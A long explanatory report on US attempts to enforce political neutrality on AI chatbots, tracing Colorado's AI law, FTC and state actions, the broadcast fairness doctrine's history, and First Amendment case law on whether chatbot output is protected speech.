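
The Justice Department moved to join xAI's challenge to Colorado's AI law on 24 April. This was its first intervention in a challenge to a state's AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Justice Department (2026) made only the equal protection argument, saying that Colorado was forcing companies to prevent unintended differences between races and sexes while permitting discrimination designed to advance diversity. Harmeet Dhillon, who heads its Civil Rights Division, said such laws make companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology".

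Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung paused the case on 27 April, soon after it began, at the joint request of xAI, the department and Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser. They asked for the pause because the legislature might replace the act. In the motion, which StateScoop (2026) quoted, Weiser said he didn't intend to enforce the act or any replacement until the state had finished writing rules for it. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), the order also protects xAI from penalties for anything it does up to 14 days after a ruling on its request to block the law. xAI has to file that request within 28 days of the final rules.

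The pause left the constitutional questions undecided, and courts may never resolve them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which supports state regulation of AI, noted in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the replacement law removed many of the provisions xAI had challenged, so some or all of xAI's claims could be moot.

The timing suggests that the lawsuit did not cause the repeal. Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026) reports that a state working group had proposed a much narrower law on 17 March, three weeks before xAI sued. Federal pressure may have contributed. Executive Order 14365 had named Colorado in December, and the National Law Review attributed the rewrite partly to pressure from the administration.

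### Who decides what is accurate?

xAI's free-speech complaint was about a state interfering with its model. Critics of the FTC made a similar complaint about the federal government. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three digital rights groups, asked the agency to withdraw the proposal. They imagined the same policy for newspapers: an agency declares that readers expect the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological goal must change its editing or print a permanent disclaimer. Few people would call that consumer protection.

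The groups also argued that the FTC has no baseline to measure distortion against. A single claim in an answer can be accurate or inaccurate, but a whole model can't be, and neither can a search engine's ranking. A model fresh from pretraining also isn't a more truthful version that the developer later distorted.

The agency would probably answer that it is regulating what companies claim about their products, not what the products write. That is a good answer in some cases. An investigator could show that xAI had hidden the instruction about Musk and Trump by reading the system prompt and the advertisements, without judging Grok's opinions. The answer is much weaker if the evidence of steering is what the model wrote, because an official would then have to decide which answer was accurate and how far the model's answer departed from it.

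The proposal's wording adds to the suspicion that the officials would favour one side. The FTC warns about companies that suppress accuracy for the sake of "so-called 'equity'", but gives no comparable example of a conservative goal. *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, a Reuters report by Rozen and Godoy (2026), noted that Ferguson had already used the agency's powers in other cases that addressed conservative grievances. A later commission could use the same power to favour the other side, by deciding that a model's answers on climate change or vaccines deceive consumers, and the three groups said they would object to that too.

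Fear of such a precedent was the most common concern across the political spectrum in the more than 300 comments the FTC received, according to CyberScoop. Two members of Congress, Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Michael Lawler, made the narrower request that the agency clarify that companies could still prevent their models from discriminating by race, religion, sex or age. There is also a separate First Amendment question about whether the government could force a company to publish the disclaimer at all.

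### Missouri and the ranking of presidents

A year earlier, in July 2025, Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's Republican attorney general, had made a similar argument in letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. A conservative website had asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism, and some had put Trump last. Bailey suggested that ranking Trump last might be a deceptive practice under Missouri's consumer protection law. He thought the ranking was plainly false given Trump's record, including his decision to move the US embassy in Israel to Jerusalem.

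Bailey asked the companies for documents about any decision to suppress or downgrade information to produce a "deliberately curated response". Read literally, this request could cover much of how a company trains a model. He also suggested that biased answers could make the companies lose the legal immunity that websites have for material their users post.

Bailey's evidence was poor. He accused Microsoft over a ranking of presidents that its Copilot chatbot had refused to give. A single set of answers is also weak evidence of political lean, and ranking presidents on antisemitism is largely a judgment about which actions matter most. Bailey treated an answer he disliked as a sign of hidden steering, while the FTC at least tried to distinguish the two.

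He left office that September to become co-deputy director of the FBI, without having sued any of the four companies.

### Demands from Congress

Congressional Republicans first investigated pressure from the Biden administration. In March 2025 Jim Jordan, the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, demanded that 16 technology companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic but not xAI, hand over their communications with that administration. He wanted to find out whether officials had "coerced or colluded" with them to censor lawful speech in AI products.

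Congress can legitimately investigate informal pressure from officials, since it is hard to discover in any other way. But the demand to the 16 companies also covered their efforts to reduce bias in their models, so they had to explain to a hostile committee why they had done work that the previous administration encouraged. A committee can't order a company to retrain a model, and there is no known finding against any of the companies.

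Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, got a quicker result in October 2025 when she complained to Google that Gemma, its open model for developers, had invented a rape allegation against her and supplied links that didn't support it. She called this defamation and part of a pattern of bias against conservatives. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people could try it, saying it had never meant the model for factual questions from the public. Developers could still use it by other means. Under the FTC's later proposal, an invented allegation like this would probably count as a hallucination rather than deception, unless someone showed that Google had steered the model towards it.

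## What happened when the United States enforced balance on broadcasters?

The US government enforced political balance on radio and television for almost forty years, while officials have barely begun to enforce it on chatbots. Under the fairness doctrine, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, could order a station to air views it had left out and could refuse to renew its licence. The FCC adopted the doctrine in 1949 and dropped it in 1987 because it had concluded that the doctrine made stations avoid controversy. Whether the doctrine had that effect overall is still disputed.

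### The two duties

Before 1927, American stations chose their own frequencies and interfered with each other's signals, so Congress created a commission to license them in the public interest. The commission soon began judging what stations aired. In 1928 it warned WEVD, a New York station owned by the Socialist Party, to operate with "due regard for the opinions of others", according to *Chilling the Internet?* (Hazlett and Sosa, 1997), a critical history of broadcast regulation published by the Cato Institute. The commission's successor, the FCC, banned stations from giving their own opinions for most of the 1940s. The ban came from a case about a Boston station whose owner aired commentary hostile to President Franklin Roosevelt.

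In 1949 the FCC replaced this ban with two duties. A station had to cover controversial issues that were important to its community, and it had to give opposing views a reasonable opportunity to be heard. The station could choose the speakers and the format, and the FCC judged its coverage as a whole, so a single programme could be one-sided. But the station had to carry the other side for free if nobody would pay to present it, and had to find someone to present it if nobody came forward.

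In 1967 the FCC turned two parts of the doctrine into detailed regulations. The personal attack rule applied when a broadcast on a controversial issue attacked the honesty, character or integrity of a person or group. The station then had a week to send the target notice of the broadcast, a script, tape or summary of the attack, and an offer of time to reply. The political editorial rule gave a station 24 hours to make a similar offer to the opponents of any candidate it endorsed. These rules were much easier to apply than the general duty of balance, because an official could check whether a station had sent a letter but had to judge whether its coverage of nuclear power had been fair.

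### From complaint to licence

A listener who thought a station was one-sided on an issue had to complain to the station first. If that didn't help, the listener could write to the FCC with evidence that the issue was controversial and that the station hadn't covered the other side in its other programs. If the FCC's staff found the evidence strong enough, they asked the station to explain itself, and then decided whether it had acted reasonably.

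The FCC's *Fairness Report* (1985), the agency's own review of the doctrine, quotes James McKinney, who was in charge of this work. His staff listened to tapes, read local newspapers to learn whether an issue was controversial in a town that might be 2,000 miles away, and then used stopwatches to time how many seconds each side had received. They also had to decide what the words meant, such as whether an advertisement supported nuclear power or something related to it.

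A station that lost usually had to air more of the missing viewpoint. The FCC could also count the violation against it when its licence came up for renewal, which in 1969 happened every three years. By 1985 licences lasted five years for television and seven for radio.

The FCC pursued few complaints. In the 1973 fiscal year it received about 2,400 and asked the station to respond to only 94 of them, so at most 4% ended against a station, according to a ruling by the D.C. Circuit (1979), a federal appeals court. In 1984 the FCC received 6,787 complaints and inquiries about the doctrine. Nearly all its rulings against stations concerned the second duty. It enforced the first duty only once, in 1976, against a West Virginia station that had failed to cover strip mining.

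### Red Lion and the shortage of frequencies

On 27 November 1964 WGCB, a small Pennsylvania radio station, aired a 15-minute talk by the evangelist Billy James Hargis. In it, Hargis attacked Fred Cook, a journalist who had written a critical book about Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate in that month's presidential election. Hargis said that a newspaper had fired Cook for making false charges against city officials and that Cook had then worked for a left-wing magazine with Communist links. Cook demanded free time to reply. The station offered to sell him time at the price Hargis had paid, which Hazlett and Sosa put at $7.50. The FCC ruled that the station must give Cook the time whether or not he paid, and its owner, Red Lion Broadcasting, challenged the ruling in court.

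In *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the FCC's ruling, along with the personal attack and political editorial rules, by eight votes to none. The justices reasoned from the shortage of frequencies. If 100 people want to broadcast and there are only ten frequencies, the government has to turn 90 away. The ten who get licences have no better constitutional claim to the airwaves than the others, so the government may make them share. It could have divided each frequency between several users by the day or the week, so it could also take the milder step of making a station give up a few minutes for a reply. The Court concluded that the rights of viewers and listeners, not those of broadcasters, were "paramount".

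This reasoning doesn't support a similar rule for people who write or publish, since one person's pamphlet doesn't stop another person from printing one. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Court unanimously struck down a Florida law that gave candidates a right of reply in newspapers.

The broadcasters had also warned that stations would drop controversial subjects to avoid giving away airtime. The U.S. Supreme Court called this "at best speculative". It relied on the FCC's assurances and noted that the agency could force timid stations to cover public issues. But the justices said they would reconsider if experience showed that the doctrine reduced the volume and quality of coverage. The main question for the next twenty years was therefore how large this "chilling effect" was.

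### Presidents as complainants

The Court had treated Cook as a private citizen defending his name. His complaint was also part of a Democratic Party campaign. Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, described the campaign in a 1975 book, and Hazlett and Sosa retell his account. The campaign began under President John F. Kennedy, when a committee that the Democrats had set up and funded demanded free reply time from stations that criticised his nuclear test ban treaty. The party used the same method in the 1964 election, monitoring right-wing radio and giving out kits that explained how to demand airtime. The campaign sent 1,035 letters to stations and obtained 1,678 hours of free time.

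Bill Ruder, an assistant secretary of commerce under Kennedy, later said the strategy was to "challenge and harass right-wing broadcasters" until they found it too expensive to continue. A former FCC employee who advised the Democratic Party predicted in a confidential report that small stations would start dropping the programmes if the demands continued. The party had hired Cook to write about the right and had ordered 50,000 copies of his Goldwater book in advance. Its monitors heard Hargis's broadcast and alerted Cook.

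The evidence of the campaign's purpose is strong because it comes from the people who ran it, but the evidence of its effect is thinner. Hazlett and Sosa report that most stations stopped carrying Hargis, but stations drop programmes for many reasons. The 1,678 hours were also an intended result of the doctrine, since listeners to one-sided stations heard the other side. Cook would have been entitled to reply to an attack on his character no matter who had told him about it.

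President Richard Nixon's staff pressured the national networks instead. His aide Charles Colson visited the heads of all three in 1970 and then telephoned CBS executives about once a month for two and a half years. Another aide proposed an "official monitoring system" run through the FCC. When CBS gave the Democrats time to answer five Nixon speeches, several of them about Vietnam policy, the Republican National Committee filed a fairness complaint asking for time to respond to the Democrats. The FCC agreed, but the D.C. Circuit overturned its decision.

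Nixon also said privately in 1972 that the Washington Post would have "damnable, damnable problems" over its Watergate reporting, because it owned television stations whose licences needed renewing. Allies of the administration challenged the licences of the Post's two Florida stations, which survived at considerable cost. But these were licence challenges, not fairness complaints, and a president could have encouraged them without the fairness doctrine. In 1985 some of the doctrine's supporters argued that officials who want to punish a broadcaster have plenty of other tools, and the FCC replied that this did not justify keeping the doctrine.

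Politics also influenced the FCC's decisions. Ray (1990), who spent seventeen years as head of the division that handled complaints, looked for consistent principles in the agency's licensing and disciplinary decisions in *FCC The Ups and Downs of Radio TV Regulation*. He found that the decisions shifted with the political climate under both parties.

### The station that lost its licence

The FCC applied the doctrine most severely to WXUR, a religious station near Philadelphia that aired a lot of right-wing opinion. The official who heard the evidence thought the station should keep its licence because he found it "almost inconceivable" that any station could have broadcast a greater variety of opinions on so many issues. The FCC overruled him in 1970. It accepted that WXUR had aired opposing views, but held that its coverage was unbalanced overall because opponents had to speak in "an antagonistic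 setting", with a hostile host.

WXUR is an imperfect example of the doctrine silencing people, though it is often cited as proof, including by the FCC in 1985. Besides fairness violations, the agency found that the station had broken the personal attack rule and misled officials about the programmes it planned to air. The appeals court upheld the decision in 1972 because of the misleading statements, without agreeing on the fairness violations. Still, a station that discussed politics far more than most went off the air, a risk that stations playing music all day did not face.

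### The FCC turns against its own rule

The FCC's 1985 argument centred on the imbalance between the fairness doctrine's two duties. The duty to cover controversial issues was easy to meet, because the agency presumed that stations were complying and let them choose their issues. The duty to present contrasting views applied to every controversial item a station aired, even one it had no obligation to cover. Each extra programme on a disputed subject therefore added risk, and a cautious manager would air the minimum.

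Defending a broadcast could take a lot of money and staff time, even when the station won. KREM-TV in Spokane, Washington, faced a complaint over its coverage of a bond issue for a world's fair. The FCC took 20 months to clear the station, which by then had spent at least $20,000 on lawyers and about 480 hours of its managers' and news staff's time. Spokane's three television stations together had made about $494,000 in profit in 1972. NBC spent about $100,000 over four years defending an award-winning documentary on pension abuses.

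Broadcasters also described programmes they had dropped or refused. A radio station in California cancelled a series on religious cults, and one in Pennsylvania cancelled a series on the Jewish organisation B'nai B'rith because it expected complaints from extremist groups. One television station refused a paid programme about the nuclear arms race.

Most of these accounts came from companies that wanted the doctrine abolished, and the largest group, 45 of them, came from their trade association. One coalition of critics argued that 33 of the association's examples showed no real chilling effect; some, for instance, only expressed hostility to the rule. The FCC answered that broadcasters knew best why they had dropped a programme, and that admitting to timidity could get them into trouble with their regulator. This is a reasonable defence of the individual accounts, but they can't show how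 common the effect was, because nobody had taken a representative sample of the thousands of stations on the air.

The more convincing evidence came from the doctrine's supporters. The Public Media Center, which helped campaigners win airtime, told the FCC about a California vote on bottle deposits. Supporters of the deposit wrote to 500 stations asking for free time to answer the industry's advertisements, and suggested that stations could avoid this by not selling the industry any time. Fewer than a third of the stations sold the industry time. Before a vote on smoking in Miami, ten stations refused tobacco industry advertisements after receiving a similar letter. The Center was boasting about its methods, so it had no reason to exaggerate how much they suppressed.

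The FCC also worried that the doctrine favoured conventional opinions. Stations only had to air opposing views that were "major" or "significant", so officials had to decide which opinions qualified. A socialist or a segregationist was less likely to get airtime to reply than a Democrat or a Republican.

### Who gained from the rule

The same report also contains evidence that the doctrine helped people get their views on air. In another campaign the Public Media Center described, an anti-nuclear group contacted every radio station running the nuclear industry's advertisements and filed a complaint against the largest. Within days, all of them were airing the group's advertisements for free. After a complaint about cigarette advertising on CBS, the FCC required stations that carried such advertisements to broadcast anti-smoking messages too. Without the rule, the public would probably have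 heard less from opponents of nuclear power and smoking, since the anti-nuclear group had little money and the tobacco industry had a great deal.

The doctrine also gave listeners a way to challenge segregationist stations in the South. The United Church of Christ used it against Lamar Life Broadcasting, which ran such a station in Mississippi. In 1965 the FCC refused the company a full-term licence, and an appeals court then held that this was too lenient. Twenty years later, the church told the FCC that if the doctrine had moderated such abuses, it had served its purpose. The FCC objected that the doctrine was not meant to suppress any viewpoint, "however abhorrent".

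The National Rifle Association and a trade group for glass packaging both supported the doctrine, even though they reported that stations had refused their advertisements for fear of having to give opponents free time. The glass packaging group did want to change the free-time requirement. Both groups presumably valued their own right to reply. Hedblom (1988) argued after the repeal that access to the airwaves would become less equal, since a station could now sell time to one side and ignore the other.

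### Repeal, and a court that declined to settle the question

The FCC left the doctrine in place in 1985 because it wasn't sure whether Congress had made it law in 1959. The D.C. Circuit ruled the next year that Congress had not. Congress then passed a bill to make the doctrine law, but President Ronald Reagan vetoed it. On 4 August 1987 the FCC abolished the doctrine while deciding a case about WTVH, a television station in Syracuse, New York. The station had run advertisements calling a nuclear power plant a "sound investment", and a local peace group had complained that it never aired the other side. The FCC had originally agreed with the group, but it now dropped the complaint and declared the doctrine unconstitutional and bad policy.

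In *Syracuse Peace Council v. Federal Communications Commission* (1989), the D.C. Circuit upheld the repeal on policy grounds alone. The judges accepted that the doctrine had deterred some speech, since a rule that burdens an activity usually reduces it. They also accepted the FCC's finding that stations had multiplied. By 1984, 96% of homes with a television could receive at least five channels over the air, up from 83% in 1972.

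The D.C. Circuit was puzzled by the FCC's claim that the fairness doctrine had reduced coverage overall. Showing this would require defining the quality of coverage and weighing the programmes the rule produced against those it prevented. "We are frankly uncertain how anyone could be sure either way," the court wrote. It upheld the FCC's decision because agencies may make predictions and value judgments, and the FCC thought that speech the government forced on stations was worth less than speech they chose.

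The court didn't decide whether the doctrine was constitutional, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1990. *Red Lion* therefore remained the law even though the rule it had upheld was gone. The personal attack and political editorial rules lasted much longer. The FCC deadlocked over repealing them in 1998, and the *Joint Statement of Commissioners Powell and Furchtgott-Roth* (1998) called them impossible to reconcile with the 1987 decision. The D.C. Circuit ordered the agency to abolish them in 2000 (Magarian, 2012).

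### What radio did next

The repeal made it possible to compare stations with and without the rule. In *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?*, the economists Hazlett and Sosa (1997) reported a clear break in the trend around 1987, when news and talk formats began to grow faster than others. Their companion paper for Cato gives the numbers, sorting stations by main format and counting news, talk, news/talk and public affairs as "information".

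| | 1975 | 1987 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information formats, share of AM stations | 4.29% | 6.71% | 27.60% |
| Information formats, share of FM stations | 4.64% | – | 7.39% |

Few policy changes are followed by a shift as large as the one on AM radio after the fairness doctrine ended. The shift was also contrary to what many of the doctrine's supporters had predicted. They expected stations to broadcast less about public affairs once they no longer had to.

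A rival explanation is that music moved to FM. FM sounds better and had been able to broadcast in stereo since 1961, and by 1979 it had more listeners than AM. AM stations needed programming that didn't depend on sound quality, and talk was a natural choice. The difference between the two bands supports this explanation, because the fairness doctrine had applied equally to both, yet information formats grew by less than three percentage points on FM in twenty years.

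The growth of other AM formats supports the same conclusion. Between 1975 and 1995, the number of AM stations with a sports format rose from zero to 325, and the number broadcasting mainly in Spanish rose from 62 to 286. The fairness doctrine had done little to discourage talk about sports, so AM stations were evidently looking more generally for alternatives to music.

If AM's loss of music listeners to FM had been the only cause, much of the growth in information formats should have come before the repeal. FM had overtaken AM eight years earlier, but in 1987 information formats still made up under 7% of AM stations. Cheap satellite distribution may also have contributed. It let one programme reach hundreds of stations, and Rush Limbaugh's conservative talk show went national in 1988. The repeal probably helped, since a station carrying three hours of Limbaugh a day would otherwise have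 faced constant demands for replies, but the format data don't show how much of the increase it caused.

The study also doesn't measure whether listeners heard a wider range of opinions. It counts both a station with a conservative host all day and a station that gives each party half the day as talk, though the doctrine's defenders cared about the difference between them.

### The rules that survive

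Two other rules on political content outlived the fairness doctrine. The equal-time rule, which Congress passed in 1927, requires a station that gives airtime to one candidate to offer the same opportunity to the candidate's opponents. It exempts newscasts, news interviews, news documentaries and live coverage of news events. The FCC's news distortion policy bars stations from deliberately slanting news reports. The agency has traditionally required evidence from outside the broadcast, such as a manager's order to falsify a story, so that it wouldn't have to judge whether the report was true.

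The FCC has recently used both rules more aggressively. In January 2025 its new chairman, Brendan Carr, revived complaints against the three main networks that his predecessor had just dismissed. One accused CBS of distorting the news when it edited an interview with Kamala Harris, the Democratic presidential candidate. Another accused NBC of breaking the equal-time rule by putting her on *Saturday Night Live* shortly before the election, although NBC gave Trump free airtime the following day.

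In January 2026 the FCC's staff warned talk shows not to assume that their interviews with candidates counted as news. A month later the CBS host Stephen Colbert told viewers that the network's lawyers had kept him from airing an interview with James Talarico, a Democrat running for the Senate in Texas. CBS denied forbidding it and said it had only advised that the interview might entitle two other candidates to equal time. Colbert posted it on YouTube, where the equal-time rule doesn't apply. The FCC hadn't ruled against anyone, but a network had become more cautious about a political interview, much as KREM-TV's managers might have.

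### What carries over to chatbots

The scarcity argument applies poorly to chatbots. Nobody needs a government licence to release one, and one company's model doesn't prevent another from working. Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, but that is an economic barrier, which newspapers have also faced. A user who dislikes one chatbot's politics can switch to another in seconds, whereas a listener in a small town in 1964 might have had only a few stations.

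Presenting both sides also costs a chatbot company much less than it cost a broadcaster. A station that gave Cook 15 minutes could not sell that time. A model can add the other side's argument in a paragraph, and the user can ask for more. The company would therefore avoid much of the cost that made stations refuse political advertisements.

The burden of dealing with regulators would remain, and so would the imbalance between the first duty, to cover controversial issues, and the second, to cover them fairly. A station could avoid complaints by playing music, and a chatbot can avoid them even more easily by declining to discuss politics. Most of the American demands on AI companies resemble the second duty without the first, since they penalise a slanted answer but not a refusal. The limit on refusals in the GSA's March draft came closest to the first duty. The FCC's experience suggests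 that such a duty would have little effect unless officials were willing to enforce it, which would involve them in deciding which questions a model must answer.

Officials would also have a harder job than McKinney did. His staff could replay a tape of what everyone had heard, but a chatbot's answers vary and are usually private, so regulators would have to rely on test questions. Someone would still have to decide which opposing views were significant enough to include.

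Partisan complaints would be easier to produce about chatbots than they were about broadcasters. In 1964, the Democrats needed people to monitor small stations around the country. A campaign today could send a chatbot thousands of questions overnight and forward only the worst answers to a friendly official. In 2025, Missouri's attorney general acted on even less than that, a test by a single website.

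## Could a law order private models to be neutral?

The scarcity argument used to uphold the fairness doctrine doesn't fit chatbots, so a law ordering them to be neutral would have to meet the ordinary tests for laws that affect speech. It would almost certainly fail if a chatbot's political answers are someone's speech, but might well survive otherwise. In July 2026, Columbia Journalism Review noted that courts had given no definitive guidance on whether such answers are anyone's speech.

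### Whose speech is a chatbot's answer?

The model itself is the least likely to count as the speaker. Courts have extended free-speech rights to corporations, but corporations consist of people, and *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argued that judges are unlikely to give a language model rights of its own. Its answers might still count as an amplified form of human speech, but the human would have to be the user or someone at the developer.

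Developers claim to act as editors. A newspaper speaks through its choice of which letters to print, even though its readers wrote them. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argued that AI companies make similar choices when they select training data, set a model's objectives and decide on its guardrails. (By September he was working for NetChoice, a trade association that challenges state internet laws in court.)

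The Supreme Court has already protected one kind of interactive software. In Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association (2011), it struck down a California law against selling violent video games to children. The Court held that games communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, as books and films do, and also through the player's interaction with the virtual world. The player affects what appears on the screen, much as a prompt affects a chatbot's answer, and Fentonmiller considers the two legally indistinguishable. Unlike a chatbot's answers, however, the dialogue in those games was written by people.

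Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF cite a 2014 ruling by a federal court in New York that is closer to the political question. Activists had sued the Chinese search engine Baidu for leaving pro-democracy material out of its results. The judge ruled for Baidu because the First Amendment protected its judgments about what to show, even though an algorithm applied them.

Users may have a stronger First Amendment claim than developers. *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (Lemley, Henderson and Volokh, 2023) tentatively concludes that the First Amendment protects AI output, partly because of its creators' rights but more because of users' rights to listen and to speak. The right to listen doesn't depend on the speaker having rights. In Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad until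 the addressee asked for it. The law violated the rights of Americans who wanted to read the material, even though a foreign government has no First Amendment rights. Users exercise their own right to speak when, for example, they draft a campaign speech with a chatbot.

Salib (2024) rejected these theories in *AI outputs are not protected speech*, arguing that nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating when a model produces text. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, made a similar argument in a brief to a Florida court. It said that models generate text by statistical methods, without human intent or expressive purpose, and that copyright law already denies protection to work that no human created. This is a serious objection to the editor theory, because a particular answer may surprise the developer as much as the user, which makes it odd to call the answer the developer's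 message. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) countered that denying protection cuts human agency out of a new way of communicating.

Both camps also argue from consequences. Salib fears that free-speech protection would endanger safety rules for advanced AI. *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), by the free speech group FIRE, warned that without protection the government would have "almost limitless power" over what AI systems tell people, and EFF suggested that it could ban chatbots that criticise the administration. Salib's fear seems somewhat overstated, because Volokh (2024) pointed out in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* that protected speech is still subject to defamation law and other established exceptions. However, a safety rule that restricted particular answers could face strict scrutiny. EFF's fear is more relevant to a neutrality law, because such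 a law would itself be about political opinion.

The answer may also differ between developers. At a panel held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Megan Iorio of EPIC said that some of what developers do to create chatbots is expressive, and rejected the extreme answers on either side. Arya, for example, gives conservative answers because people at Gab decided it should. It is much harder to call a lean the company's speech if the model picked it up from its pretraining text and nobody at the company chose it. This makes it difficult to legislate against bias, because politicians object more to a slant the more deliberate it is, and a deliberate slant also gives the company a stronger claim that it is speech.

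### Rulings on chatbots so far

Judges have mostly considered the question in lawsuits about harm rather than politics. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her teenage son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself following conversations with chatbots on its app, Character.AI. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing that users had a right to receive the chatbots' speech.

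In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway ruled in Garcia v. Character Technologies that the company could rely on its users' First Amendment rights, but was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that its chatbots' output was speech. The company had compared the chatbots with video games and social media without properly explaining how they were alike. *The Listener's First Amendment* describes her refusal as tied to the early stage of the case, not as a holding that output is unprotected. The case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the point.

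Conway relied on a question that Justice Amy Coney Barrett had asked in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), a US Supreme Court case about social media. Barrett thought that if people at a platform decide to remove posts that promote a certain candidate, and write an algorithm to find them, the First Amendment would protect the removal because the algorithm carries out a human choice. She asked, but didn't answer, whether a human being has chosen to exclude any particular view when people tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leave it to work out what is hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second case.

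A chatbot that answers political questions may look more like the first. People at Anthropic, for example, chose Claude's list of traits and the even-handedness passage in its system prompt. Developers make fewer choices about what a character says to one user in a role-play.

Other cases point in different directions. In 2025, a Georgia court ruled against Mark Walters, a radio host who had sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT made up an embezzlement accusation against him. According to *The Listener's First Amendment*, the court applied ordinary defamation law as though the output were a publisher's speech. In a newer federal case, a widow says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack at Florida State University that killed her husband. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she has asked the court to reject OpenAI's First Amendment defence.

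In August 2026 a federal court in San Jose held that the First Amendment protects blocking posts but not recommending them. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) attacked the ruling. The ruling concerned how large technology companies handle other people's posts, and other courts don't have to follow it. If they did, and applied it to chatbots, a company's rule against certain answers would have firmer protection than a model's unexplained preference for one argument over another.

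### From the flag salute to the wedding website

If a court treats a chatbot's answers as speech, the government would have to reconcile a neutrality law with eighty years of decisions against compelled speech. The first was West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette (1943). West Virginia required pupils to salute the flag, and schools expelled Jehovah's Witnesses who refused on religious grounds. The Supreme Court held that no official may prescribe "what shall be orthodox in politics, nationalism, religion, or other matters of opinion".

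Barnette was about individual conscience, which a software company doesn't have. Miami Herald v. Tornillo (1974) extended the idea to a business that publishes many people's views. Pat Tornillo, a candidate for the Florida legislature, had used the state's right-of-reply law to demand that the newspaper print his replies to editorials attacking him. The Court held that editors, not the state, decide what goes into a newspaper, though it had some sympathy for the law's defenders, who said that a few owners had gained too much power over public opinion. It also feared that editors would avoid controversy so they wouldn't have to print replies, a danger it had called speculative when broadcasters raised it five years earlier.

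Pacific Gas & Electric v. Public Utilities Commission (1986) involved a utility that put a newsletter with its opinions on energy policy into customers' billing envelopes. California ordered the utility to include material from a consumer group that disagreed with it. The Court held that offering the public a wider variety of views couldn't justify making the company carry speech it opposed.

A speaker doesn't need a clear message to have this protection. The organisers of Boston's St Patrick's Day parade accepted nearly every group that applied, across many causes, but refused a gay and lesbian group that wanted to march under its own banner. Massachusetts courts ordered them to admit it. In Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston (1995), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the order, because each group in a parade affects what the parade expresses. A developer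 whose chatbot discusses almost anything could likewise claim the right to exclude a few views.

In 303 Creative v. Elenis (2023), Lorie Smith, a web designer in Colorado, wanted to make wedding websites but not for same-sex couples, and feared that the state's anti-discrimination law would force her to make those too. The Supreme Court ruled for her, six to three, because the state would be making her create speech she didn't believe. A chatbot also writes to order, but the comparison is weaker on authorship. Smith would have written each site herself, while no employee of OpenAI composes a chatbot's answer about abortion.

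### Florida and Texas try to rebalance social media

*Moody* is the most relevant decision because Florida and Texas had the same complaint about social media that the Trump administration now has about chatbots. In 2021 both states passed laws to stop large platforms from suppressing conservative opinions. The Texas law covered platforms with over 50 million monthly users and barred them from removing, demoting or labelling a post because of its viewpoint. The state's lawyer explained that a platform could remove every post about Al-Qaeda, but could not remove only those that supported it. Florida's law, among other things, barred platforms from giving less prominence to posts by or about political candidates. Both laws also required platforms to explain removals to the users affected.

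NetChoice, whose members include Facebook and YouTube, asked the courts to strike down both laws entirely. One appeals court blocked most of the Florida law, while another upheld the Texas law, reasoning that content moderation was "not speech" and that a state could in any case act to protect "a diversity of ideas".

The Supreme Court vacated both decisions and sent the cases back. Neither appeals court had worked out what else the laws covered, such as direct messages or Gmail's filters, so neither could say whether the unconstitutional applications outweighed the constitutional ones. The Court struck down neither law in *Moody*, but Justice Elena Kagan's opinion explained why the Texas law was unlikely to survive when applied to Facebook's News Feed or YouTube's homepage.

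Kagan reasoned that a platform creates its own expressive product when it decides which posts to show, rank and label under its own rules, just as an editor or parade organiser does, even if it lets nearly everything through. Texas needed a valid reason to override those choices, and the only one it offered was that the mix of views was skewed. She wrote that it was no job for government "to 'un-bias' what it thinks biased". States may use other means to give the public a range of views, such as enforcing competition law, but they may not change what a private speaker says in order to improve the balance.

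Texas had said its aim was to prevent "viewpoint discrimination". Kagan answered that courts use the phrase to describe something governments may not do. Texas was applying it to private companies' decisions about which views to convey, and the First Amendment protects those decisions. The same answer would apply to a law requiring "ideological neutrality" of a private chatbot.

The Court didn't need to apply strict scrutiny to reach this result. Under intermediate scrutiny, a milder test, a law must further a substantial government interest that is unrelated to suppressing speech. Kagan held that Texas's interest in balance met neither requirement.

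It is disputed how binding this is. Five justices joined the whole opinion, including the rejection of Texas's interest. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined the general principles but not their application to Texas. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for himself and two others, said that everything except the order to reconsider the cases was nonbinding commentary. He has a technical point, but a lower court is unlikely to ignore detailed guidance from a majority of the Supreme Court.

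### What *Moody* left open

In a footnote, Kagan said the Court was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour, giving them whatever they seem to want without applying independent content standards. McBrien (2024), in *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, read this to mean that the Court had protected only curation that enforces a platform's own guidelines, and that companies would have to prove that any other curation is protected.

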